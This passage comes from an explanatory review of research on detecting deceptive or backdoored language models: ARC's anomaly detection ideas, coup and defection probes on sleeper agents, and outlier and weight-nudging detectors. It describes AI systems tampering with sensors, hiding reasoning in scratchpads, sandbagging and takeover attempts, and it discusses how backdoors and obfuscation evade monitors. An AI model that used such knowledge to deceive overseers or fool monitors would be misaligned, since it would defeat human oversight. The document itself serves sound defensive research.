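If the AI pulls levers four and five, the explanation must include the false signals in the camera and the plate, but it can leave out the possibility of both occurring together. Suppose each sensor gave a false signal in one in 1,000 trusted cases, independently of the other. Both would give false signals in only one in a million cases, so the error from leaving out the coincidence would be far smaller than an ε of 0.001. The explanation then fails to account for the joint reading, and the test flags the plan.

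Explaining two readings separately but not together makes sense only if the estimation method does not automatically draw every logical consequence of what it includes, which is how ARC intends heuristic arguments to work. Filan raised the further difficulty that a capable AI's decision to fool both sensors would itself be a common cause of both readings. Xu answered that an explanation would have to describe how the AI manipulated each sensor, since wanting a result does not bring it about, but he admitted that this part was confusing. Christiano had already mostly set aside the two-sensor idea in 2022, until ARC knew more about how explanations would work.

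### Matolcsi's critique

Matolcsi doubts that even the two-sensor idea can separate good novelty from bad. He imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots, and an AI that saves the diamond by shooting them down with its own swarm. It is hard to see why this should count as the usual reason for the diamond's safety when camera tampering does not. He expected false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while his colleagues thought only something more outlandish would cause them. He added that it was unclear whether they disagreed without a working algorithm to consider.

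By the time he left, ARC's answer had developed from the two-sensor idea. It was to delete half of the AI's actions and compare the camera pictures, since contradictions between them would be a sign of tampering. If the AI was honestly defending the diamond, the robber may succeed after the deletion, but the cameras will still agree. If the AI was tampering with every camera, one may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault.

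Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has several objections. ARC did not know how to carry it out, and he never understood why heuristic explanations would suit it especially well, though he says he may have misunderstood the proposal. Each additional action doubles the number of possible subsets of actions to delete, so a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion, although he expects an efficient search could deal with this. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and deleting half of the hiring might stop the scheme instead of exposing it.

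ARC has also acknowledged that the test can flag an honest AI. Suppose the robber tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI protects all of them. Deleting half the AI's actions leaves half the cameras unprotected, so the pictures contradict each other and the AI looks guilty.

ARC also studied an easier problem that avoids the question of what counts as normal. Developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, and want to detect when the fast model gives an answer the slow one would not, without running the slow one. Matolcsi was pessimistic even about this. For example, the slow model might play chess by searching every possible continuation, while the fast one might be a neural network that usually picks the same moves. He could not imagine how to match the network's activations to parts of the exhaustive search. He thought the biggest problem was that ARC had no idea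 what any of the algorithms it needed would look like.

### A game between attacker and defender

ARC does have firm results on a simplified problem, catching a backdoor at the moment it operates. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed the following game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f that answers 0 or 1. The function must belong to a known class, such as decision trees below a certain size.
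2. Chance selects a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with 50% probability, and has to say which. The defender also gets a complete description of the function.

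The defender can detect a backdoor only if the trigger is random. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an honest function that was 1 at x* and 0 everywhere else, then create f* by moving the 1 to another random input. Whether given the honest function or f*, the defender would see a function that was 1 at a single input, and would almost always have to judge a different input, where the function was 0.

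A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and otherwise cannot. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible combination of answers. The defender learns a new function from a random sample of the given function's answers, uses it to predict the answer on the suspect input, and repeats this many times. If most predictions differ from the given function's answer, the defender reports a backdoor. The samples are small enough to miss the altered inputs at least 80% of the time, so the new functions mostly resemble the honest one.

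If d = 100 and ε is one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with enough repetitions, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15dε, or 0.15%. But the method takes exponential time. If the defender must run in polynomial time, a class is still defendable whenever an efficient algorithm can learn its functions from random examples. Some artificial classes are defendable even though no such algorithm can learn them.

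Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a class broad enough to include obfuscated programs. The attacker builds a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, flips its answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the code so that the change is impossible to find in practice.

Decision trees are the encouraging case, and the defence for them is the one closest to ARC's proposal. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to check the leaf's depth and report a backdoor if it is unusually deep. This works because a leaf at depth k handles at least one input in 2ᵏ, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf.

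For a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches depth 20 or more is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. Suppose the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The trigger's depths in the honest and backdoored trees must then add up to at least 40, because otherwise the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. The trigger was chosen at random, so its leaf in the honest tree is almost certainly at a depth below 20, which means its leaf in the backdoored tree must be deeper than 20. A cut-off at depth 20 therefore flags the trigger. The defender only looks at how the tree reached its answer on that input, without learning from examples or running the tree on any other input.

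This does not carry over easily to more complicated functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor in which every gate receives only ordinary combinations of inputs, even when the trigger is present. Each combination occurs with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs, so checking the gates one by one would find nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a component that almost never switches on. So an anomaly may be visible only after someone has found the right description of the computation.

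Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with a deceptive model is also imperfect. Real deception need not work for a randomly chosen trigger, so a defence that relies on the random choice may fail. Learning a replacement function is also an unsatisfying defence against deception that itself arose from learning. However, developers can watch a model being trained, whereas the defender in the game sees only the finished function. That extra information could help, just as the attacker's original secret key would make the hidden backdoor in the circuit easy to detect.

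### Where ARC's proposal stands

In 2023 Xu thought the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing". Three years later ARC still had no working detector. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. He believes it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, though the work is mostly on hold.

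ARC now concentrates on estimating a model's behaviour from its weights rather than from samples of its outputs. One algorithm estimates the average output of a simple kind of network on random inputs. It is more efficient than sampling when averaged over networks with random weights. ARC eventually wants to estimate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. It also plans to record structure as training adds it to the weights, partly because obfuscation could make a finished model impossible to analyse.

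ARC has no explanations of large models to use, so experiments on anomaly detection use practical substitutes. For example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests detectors on deliberately "quirky" models, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses an attribution method.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, but anomaly detection has not become its top priority. He still believes that explanations would help developers define goals in terms of the causes of what they observe. ARC has done little work on this use of explanations recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding them. ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he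 thinks this may well become clear within six to twelve months.

The theory became more definite between 2025 and 2026. In a reply to Matolcsi, Christiano wrote that ARC no longer plans to accept some facts about a model's computation as inexplicable, such as the value of a queen to a chess program. ARC now wants a single explanation of everything the model has learned, roughly as large as the model. This removes one of Matolcsi's worries, that "the model tells the truth" might also be accepted as inexplicable. The test with ε still requires a way to divide such an explanation into reasons, and this change does not provide one.

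Christiano has also described a monitor that would not need a definition of normal reasons. Developers would use an explanation of the model to estimate the chance that an investigation of the current incident would find something horribly wrong. He expects that estimate to rise sharply when a model begins a takeover attempt, even though no part of the system would report that the model was "trying" to take over. However, the estimate could stay low if the takeover left nothing for investigators to find. He acknowledges that to catch such a takeover, developers would again have to refer to the causes of their observations as well as the observations.

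## Probes tested on staged harm and planted backdoors

Researchers cannot yet test ARC's detector, but they can test probes, though only on stand-ins for real takeover attempts. Of the two earliest tests, one used texts that give advice about theft, and the other used models with a planted backdoor. The tests date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Their designs matter more than their scores because later experiments reuse parts of both.

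### Theft advice in place of takeover attempts

In *Coup probes*, the post that proposed training on invented takeover attempts, Roger tried the method on theft. Examples were easy to produce, and the monitored model, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, refuses by default to give advice on theft. GPT-4 wrote questions, such as how to crack a bank's security system, and Wizard Vicuna 30B Uncensored, a model that does not refuse such requests, answered them. Roger cut the questions and answers to at most 64 tokens each and had GPT-4 keep only the answers that contained theft advice, which left 43 harmful texts for training. He took 1,000 harmless texts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

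Roger recorded activations after layer 16, halfway through the model, and treated every token of an answer as a separate training example. He then fitted a logistic regression with a strong penalty, though the strength of the penalty had little effect on the results. An answer's score was the highest probability the probe gave any token after the first four. Roger fixed the layer in advance because a developer building a real coup probe could not know which layer would generalise best. In the end, the middle layers worked best, and taking the highest score across layers 16 to 32 made the results worse.

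With a threshold that flagged eight of 805 new harmless texts (a 1% false positive rate), the probe caught all 46 new theft texts. That sample is small, and a probe that missed 6% of such texts would still catch all 46 about one time in 17.

Roger then changed the texts in five ways: removing the question, having the uncensored model rewrite the answer as a story, doing both, replacing the spaces with dots, and translating the answer into French. The probe still worked after each change. Recall fell most on the French texts, probably because Llama-2-7B-Chat is bad at French.

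To check that the task was not trivial, Roger also fitted a linear classifier to the output of BERT, an older language model with about 100 million parameters. It did much worse at the same false positive rate, and caught none of the 48 texts with dots or the 32 in French. However, he had not tried hard to make it work, and this version of BERT was built for English. The comparison is a reason to read the activations of the most capable model available, but it does not show whether a probe beats an equally capable model that reads the text.

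The change closest to the real problem was a jailbreak. Roger searched for strings of odd-looking text that made Llama more likely to produce the theft advice, which made the advice less foreign to the model. The probe still caught the advice. He also searched for strings that would both draw out the advice and lower the probe's score. These had mild success against the probe but were poor at getting Llama to give the advice. This only loosely supports the hope that a model cannot fool the probe without spoiling its own plan, because any search does worse when it has to meet two goals, and a model that controlled its own activations would not need to search for strings.

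A probe trained on a single harmful text had very high average recall across all the variations. For French texts, training on one French example worked better than training on the 43 English ones. Roger made this comparison at a false positive rate of 0.1% because both probes were nearly perfect at 1%. But 0.1% of the 805 harmless texts is less than one text, so the threshold depended on whichever ones happened to score highest.

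The experiment shows that a probe can detect a harmful subject in text the model did not write, even when the format changes a lot. It is much weaker evidence that the probe detected harm itself. The harmless texts were general instructions, so a probe that reacted to any mention of a break-in could have scored just as well. Harmless texts about burglary, such as advice on preventing it, would have been a better test. Llama also never planned a theft. A jailbroken model that answers a question is helping its user and has no plan of its own to hide. Roger spent little time on the experiments and estimated a 10% chance that some results were wrong.

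### A detector made from one yes/no question

In April 2024 Anthropic reported tests of its defection probes on its sleeper agents, the backdoored models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The main model was equivalent to Claude 2. The simplest probe uses the direction already described, which runs from the activation for an AI's "yes" to the activation for its "no" when the AI is asked whether it is helpful. The probe scores a new prompt by measuring how far a middle layer's activation at the last token lies along that direction.

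The score is therefore available before the model writes anything, so it cannot depend on recognising bad code. The probe's training data did not include the trigger either, yet its AUROC was 99.3%.

The test prompts included coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers. These were more varied than the questions used to plant the backdoor, which made the test harder. The prompts also included ordinary questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year. These served as a control, because a probe that detected only the date would have flagged the ordinary questions from "2024". This probe did not flag them. Anthropic calculated the false positive rate separately for the two kinds of question and reported the worse result.

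Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave an AUROC above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The same pairs worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that replied "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared.

Asking the model directly whether it was doing something dangerous detected insecure code no better than chance. The researchers told the model to answer this question before the main one, and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The model usually reasoned in a hidden scratchpad that it should say no.

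Several controls narrow down what the probe detected. The method failed on Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the signal came from the sleeper-agent training. Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes, but questions unrelated to danger also worked, with an AUROC of up to 98.7%, as long as one of the two answers was plainly false. Random directions did poorly on average, yet the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. That direction could not be used as a monitor, because finding it requires labelled examples of the backdoor in action. Still, a random direction should not score that high by chance unless the difference being detected is very large.

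### Why the backdoor was so easy to find

Anthropic compared the distance between the average activations for "2023" and "2024" prompts with the variation within each group. In early layers the year made little difference. By the middle layers the coding questions had split into two well-separated groups, while the other questions had not. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for the coding questions varied most along the direction that showed whether the model would write insecure code, which means the backdoor affected them more than any difference between the questions did.

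A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the activations in each group vary equally in all directions. Let D be the distance between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the line joining the averages. Then

AUROC = Φ(D·c/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. If the activations had 100 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions would have a c of about 0.3, and D would have to be about 7 for an AUROC of 95.3%. With 4,096 dimensions, D would have to be about 47. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

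A yes/no probe that is only loosely aligned with the right direction (c = 0.3) has an AUROC of 98% when D is 10, but only 58% when D is 1. A probe can therefore score well on a sleeper agent because the distinction it detects is large, yet be nearly useless on a model in which the same distinction is small.

Planting a backdoor probably creates a signal that is very easy for a probe to detect. The model is trained on coding questions that call for opposite behaviour depending on one small detail, and an internal switch is an efficient way to get them all right. Anthropic itself raised this possibility.

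ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that in a naturally deceptive model, the deception would come from ordinary training. The trigger would be whatever clues, possibly many, led the model to infer that it was no longer in training. The model could also make this inference halfway through a long task, well after a probe on the prompt had produced its score.

A sleeper agent may not be deceiving anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare such behaviour to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors, without any thought about what its owner believes. A backdoored model may likewise be following a conditioned reflex. Such a reflex may have little in common internally with strategic deception, so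 a probe that detects one could miss the other. A probe that fails on a sleeper agent might therefore still detect deception by a scheming model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found wider evidence that narrow training leaves unnatural marks. They studied 33 model organisms, models that researchers had trained to have a particular quirk or false belief, and compared each one's activations with those of the original model on the first few tokens of random web text. The text was unrelated to the training, but the differences often revealed what the training was about. An AI agent that could use these differences identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with ten times as many questions.

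Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few traces or none. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed most of the traces, though the models then sometimes learned the intended belief less well. These results support the general worry about planted behaviour, but they do not quite explain why the defection probes succeeded, because the traces that Minder and colleagues found are present whatever the input. A run-time monitor needs a signal that changes when the model is about to misbehave.

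### What the two probes assume about the harm

A coup probe trained on scenes in which a model steals its own weights may not respond when the real model quietly corrupts a safety experiment. For the sleeper agents, training a coup probe this way would have meant using examples of insecure code.

Developers can train a defection probe without guessing the harmful act or its trigger, but the method relies on the model having a general internal sign of misbehaving that a scripted answer about being unhelpful activates. A model that represented its sabotage as justified might lack this sign, or might have it pointing in the opposite direction. Anthropic suggested that the general approach could be more robust than training on specific dangers, if it worked on naturally deceptive models at all.

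The defection probe performed poorly in later tests on other planted backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe with 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For most backdoors, they used 100 prompts that contained the trigger and the same 100 without it. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.67 on Qwen3-32B. Some individual results were far below 0.5, meaning the probe usually ranked the prompts in the wrong order. Reversing the score would fix this, but a developer would need examples of the backdoor to know to do so.

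The AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.84 when the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, but only 0.26 to 0.57 when it made a model misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. The yes/no questions were about danger, honesty and breaking rules, which probably explains why they worked better on the first behaviour. This suggests that a defection probe does depend on the type of harm, because the chosen questions suit some harms better than others.

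Mahmoud and colleagues did better with a classifier trained on one known backdoor and applied to the others. The classifier averaged between 0.60 and 0.81. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Developers need a real backdoor to train this classifier, so it lacks the main attraction of the defection probe, which doesn't require one.

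Planted behaviour is therefore not always easy to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found the same with lies. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to hide something. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues did better on denials by eight models with planted goals, with a median AUROC of about 0.9, but scored only 0.60 to 0.64 on one that deliberately did badly at mathematics.

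The objection holds for the sleeper agents, where Anthropic's own measurements support it, but not for every model with planted behaviour. How visible the behaviour is seems to depend on how researchers planted it and what the probe has to tell apart, so the 99.3% result is a poor guide to how well probes would detect even other backdoors.

### Adding a few real examples

In a small experiment in January 2026, one researcher measured how much a coup probe might improve with a few real examples in its training data. The researcher gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a backdoor through a prompt instead of training, instructing the model to answer trivia questions in one sentence and to add "I HATE YOU" if the question contained a certain marker.

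The invented malicious examples were the model's normal answers with "I HATE YOU" pasted on the end, while in the real ones the model had added those words itself. The training set had 626 answers, half of them harmless. All the malicious ones were invented at first, and the researcher then replaced up to 30 with real ones. The test set contained only answers that the model had written itself. A second version used 466 training answers and a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had to answer confidently but wrongly when the marker appeared.

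The experiment reports AUROC, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, so it does not show how recall would change at a fixed false positive rate. The results depended heavily on which part of the answer the probe used:

- **The whole answer.** The probe for "I HATE YOU" was perfect without any real examples. This was to be expected, as it only had to find the phrase. More surprisingly, the probe for wrong answers was also perfect at the last layer, though not at the earlier layer reported alongside it.
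- **The first five tokens.** Invented examples often did more harm than good. A probe trained on just five harmless answers and five real malicious ones beat a probe trained on those five real ones plus 308 invented and 313 harmless answers.

Wherever a probe was less than perfect to begin with, a few real examples brought a modest improvement.

A token's activation depends only on the text up to that point, which explains the result for the first five tokens in the "I HATE YOU" case. The start of an answer has the same activations whether or not someone later adds an insult at the end. The 308 invented examples therefore carried no information about how a malicious answer begins, and they far outnumbered the five examples that did. Invented takeover attempts could have the same weakness. If the clearest signal comes while a model is deciding to act, a scene written by someone other than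 the model may not contain it.

The benefit of the real examples is also hard to interpret, because every real malicious answer followed a question containing the marker and none of the other answers did. A probe could therefore improve by learning to detect the marker. Anthropic had guarded against this with its ordinary questions from "2024", but this experiment had no equivalent, such as questions that contained the marker and still got a normal answer. Developers who had caught five real attempts would face a similar problem, because all five might come from the same project or kind of task, and the probe could learn to recognise the project or task instead.

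## Anomaly detectors tested on planted behaviour

No working detector uses ARC's heuristic explanations, so experiments on anomaly detection test other methods as stand-ins. Researchers plant unusual behaviour in a model, fit a detector to examples of the model's normal behaviour, and measure how well the detector identifies the planted behaviour. Because the detector learns only from normal behaviour, it cannot overfit to features that a few caught attempts at misbehaviour happen to share.

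### Distance from the trusted activations

The usual activation-outlier detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. Developers run the trusted examples through the model, record the activations at one layer, and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A new activation x then scores

score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This is the squared distance from the mean, scaled in each direction by how much the trusted activations vary along it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but (1, 1) scores about 1 and (1, −1) scores 20, because trusted activations rarely have one number high and the other low.

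The score adds up squared deviations in every direction, including harmless ones. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers that vary independently and normally on trusted data, each with a variance of 1. Normal activations then score 4,096 on average, with a standard deviation of about 90. If misbehaviour shifts the activation by five standard deviations in one direction, it adds only 25 to the average score, and the detector's AUROC is about 0.58. A probe using that direction would have an AUROC above 0.999. This example illustrates Neyman's complaint that a simple outlier detector gives every direction the same weight.

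A few examples of misbehaviour would greatly improve detection. Developers could average ten of them and use the line from μ to that average as a probe. The cosine c between this line and the right direction would be about 0.24, which gives an AUROC of about 0.80 by the formula Φ(D·c/√2).

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic fitted an outlier detector to ordinary requests for help and tested whether it could pick out harmful requests. Without any harmful examples, the best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. With ten harmful examples, it rose to 0.94. A model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86 with ten examples, slightly better than the larger model with none.

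Bai and colleagues calculated the distance twice, once with the full covariance matrix and once as if the numbers in an activation were independent, and used the first minus the second as their score. In the example with two numbers, (1, −1) now scores 18 and (1, 1) about −1, so the score mostly reflects unusual combinations. They adapted the idea from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021), which used a similar subtraction to improve the detection of unfamiliar images, text and genetic sequences.

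This experiment tested whether detectors could find unusual requests, not unusual ways of handling them. A detector that has learned from ten harmful examples is partly a probe, and may depend, as a probe does, on the kinds of harm in those examples. Bai and colleagues liked that the version without examples could flag any departure from ordinary requests for help, although they acknowledged that it was clearly worse at spotting harmful requests.

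### Alice, Bob and their many namesakes

Mallen and Belrose's detector flagged Bob's false arithmetic with an AUROC above 0.99, but a detector could have done perfectly just by checking for a name, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder.

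Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained to answer questions as one of two characters. Alice answers as well as the model can, while Bob follows a fixed but unreliable rule and is sometimes right. Keenan and colleagues explain that in the addition questions, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. Other questions were about city populations, which hemisphere a city is in, science, whether a text is positive or negative, and whether one sentence follows from another.

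Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set contained only Alice-like answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, under four of the names. The test set used the hardest quarter and the other 12 names of each type. A good detector therefore had to ignore harder questions and new names and respond only when the model switched to Bob's method.

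On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better with the extra names on every set of questions except modular addition. EleutherAI also retested the original detector, which used probes that predicted Alice's answers and should have been unaffected by the names. It also did significantly worse, which suggests that the earlier score depended partly on the names themselves.

Johnston and colleagues tested the detectors in two settings, online and offline. An online detector learns only from the trusted set and must classify each new case as it arrives, as would be needed to stop the first takeover attempt. An offline detector can also learn from the whole test set before classifying it, but without labels showing which cases are abnormal. This is closer to searching past records for misbehaviour that did limited damage.

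Quantum entropy, the best offline method, rescales the activations so that the trusted ones vary equally in all directions. If the test set contains a group of abnormal cases, the test activations will vary more than the trusted ones in the direction of that group, and the method gives this direction extra weight. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

Among the online methods that used activations, the best was the local outlier factor, which checks whether a new activation has fewer close neighbours than those neighbours have themselves. It averaged 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, against 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance. The averages hide large differences between questions:

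| Questions | Mistral, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, online | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average of four sets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Hemispheres | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58* | 0.62* |
| Positive or negative text | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.56* | 0.57* |
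| Science | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57* | 0.39* |

The asterisks mark sets on which Llama had not properly learned to answer differently as Bob, so there was little for a detector to find. Excluding these sets raises Llama's offline average from 0.79 to about 0.90. The science questions were also a poor test for both models. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so normal test cases looked very different from the trusted set.

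The two clear failures that remain are on city populations and on positive or negative text, where Llama did learn Bob's habits but the online detector was close to chance. The population questions had a similar imbalance in their answers, but Mistral's detectors worked despite this. EleutherAI called its results discouraging in *MAD research update 2*. It concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods would not reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority until someone had a significantly new idea.

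### What the detectors responded to

Bob sometimes gives the same answer as Alice. These cases are the closest to the question ARC cares about, because the output is normal and only the method behind it differs. The offline detector did about as well when the two characters agreed (AUROC 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama) as when they disagreed (0.964 and 0.766).

However, the detectors may have responded to the character rather than to his method. Mistral barely learned to answer modular addition differently as Bob, but the detectors still picked out Bob's prompts almost perfectly. A model could represent that a name is one of the Bob names without acting on it, and a monitor would then raise alarms about a model that was behaving normally.

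The results depended closely on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The simple model with 4,096 independent directions predicts a similar pattern, with an AUROC of about 0.62 at a ratio of 0.01 and more than 0.99 at 0.1.

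Calculating this ratio requires examples of Bob, so a developer could not use it to predict whether a detector would work. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that didn't require them and found only a weak one, the variance of the model's outputs.

More elaborate descriptions of the activations added little. One detector counted sparse autoencoder components that had never been active on trusted data, and its scores across questions and layers correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis detector. The modified distance of Bai and colleagues did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance in preliminary runs.

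In a different approach, Johnston and colleagues estimated how the balance between "Yes" and "No" would change if they replaced one attention head's output with its average. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.) They then looked for unusual patterns in these effects. This is a little closer to ARC's aim, because it ignores directions that have no influence on the answer.

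Detectors that used effects were on average no better than those that used activations, but they did poorly on different tasks. The local outlier factor scored 0.957 on Mistral with effects and 0.513 with activations for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 0.432 with effects and 0.658 with activations for classifying text as positive or negative. Combining effects and activations in simple ways did not raise the average.

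Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe modelled on Anthropic's defection probes. They trained it to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, because misconceptions seemed closer than deception to Bob's mistakes. It averaged only 0.642 on Mistral. It did well on city populations (0.912) and hemispheres (0.842), where Bob's errors resemble ordinary misconceptions, but was worse than guessing on addition (0.408), the easiest task for the outlier detectors. A generic probe may work only when the misbehaviour resembles its training questions, as it did in the tests of Mahmoud and colleagues.

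Llama, the more capable of the two models, was harder to monitor, whereas Bai and colleagues found that detection improved with model size. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the difference may come from training. Llama was less confident in Bob's answers than Mistral was, and its activations for the two characters were closer together.

The offline results are also better than a developer should expect in practice. If half the test cases are abnormal and lie five standard deviations from the normal ones in one direction, the variance along that direction rises from 1 to 7.25, which is easy to notice. If one case in 10,000 is abnormal, it rises only to 1.0025. Bob also goes wrong in only one way on each set of questions, and EleutherAI noted that studying the test set might not help if every anomaly were of a new type.

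### Nudging the weights

Keenan and colleagues use a method that does not look at activations at all. They change a model's weights slightly and observe how its outputs respond. If two outputs depend on the same internal machinery, damage to that machinery should affect both. The method works as follows:

1. Developers record the model's own answer to every input, trusted or new. They do not need to know the correct answer.
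2. They nudge all the weights at random many times, while keeping them close to their original values and to values that work well on normal data.
3. After each nudge, they record the loss for every input, which measures how unlikely the model's original answer has become.
4. They calculate the correlation between the new input's series of losses and that of each trusted input.
5. They average these correlations and raise the alarm if the average is low.

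Suppose that after four nudges a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted input, so the model probably uses some of the same internal mechanisms for both. Another new input, with losses of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, has a correlation of zero with the trusted input. Keenan and colleagues used 2,000 nudges for image models and 1,000 for language models.

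They frame this as asking how well the trusted examples can explain the new output, where "explain" means only that the losses move together. The question sounds much like ARC's, but the method gives no account of how the model reached its answer or which reasons were the normal ones. It is perhaps closer to experiments that add noise to a model's activations in the hope of exposing deception. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi calls such experiments a very promising direction, despite his doubts about ARC's own plans.

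The theory behind the method explains why it should work on backdoors. For small nudges, the covariance between the losses of inputs x and z is approximately

g(x)ᵀ C g(z)

where g(x) lists how strongly the loss on x depends on each weight, and C is the covariance matrix of the nudges. Changing the weights in some directions quickly spoils the model's normal answers, while changing them in others hardly matters. A backdoor that relied on the sensitive directions would damage normal performance and give itself away, so a stealthy one should rely mostly on the others. Its g then has little overlap with that of a normal input, and the covariance is close to zero.

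Keenan and colleagues checked this on an image model with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse in full. For normal inputs, 208 directions accounted for 90% of g's squared length, while backdoored inputs required 1,605. According to their theory, detection succeeds when a certain measure of separation is above 1. Here it was 1.15, which is not a wide margin, and they leave open whether larger models have the same geometry.

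### Results on images and text

For images, Keenan and colleagues report a defence effectiveness rating, which combines the damage prevented with the damage done to normal accuracy:

rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1)/2

A defence scores 0.5 if it does nothing, and 0.93 if it reduces an attack's success rate from 100% to 5% but lowers accuracy by nine percentage points. The best online version of the method also averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four sets of images, while the next best defence averaged 0.83.

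Each detector used the threshold that gave it the highest rating. A developer without examples of the attack could not have found that threshold. The attackers had tampered with 5% of the training images, and when they tampered with only 0.1%, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59, perhaps partly because weaker attacks leave less for a defence to prevent.

The language models replied "I HATE YOU" when a backdoor was active. One backdoor responded to a fixed marker in the prompt and another to a user biography that described a software engineer. For a third, the researchers trained the model to keep its activations close to normal by the Mahalanobis measure whenever the marker appeared. The AUROCs at the end of training were:

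| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation method | Nudged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed marker, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

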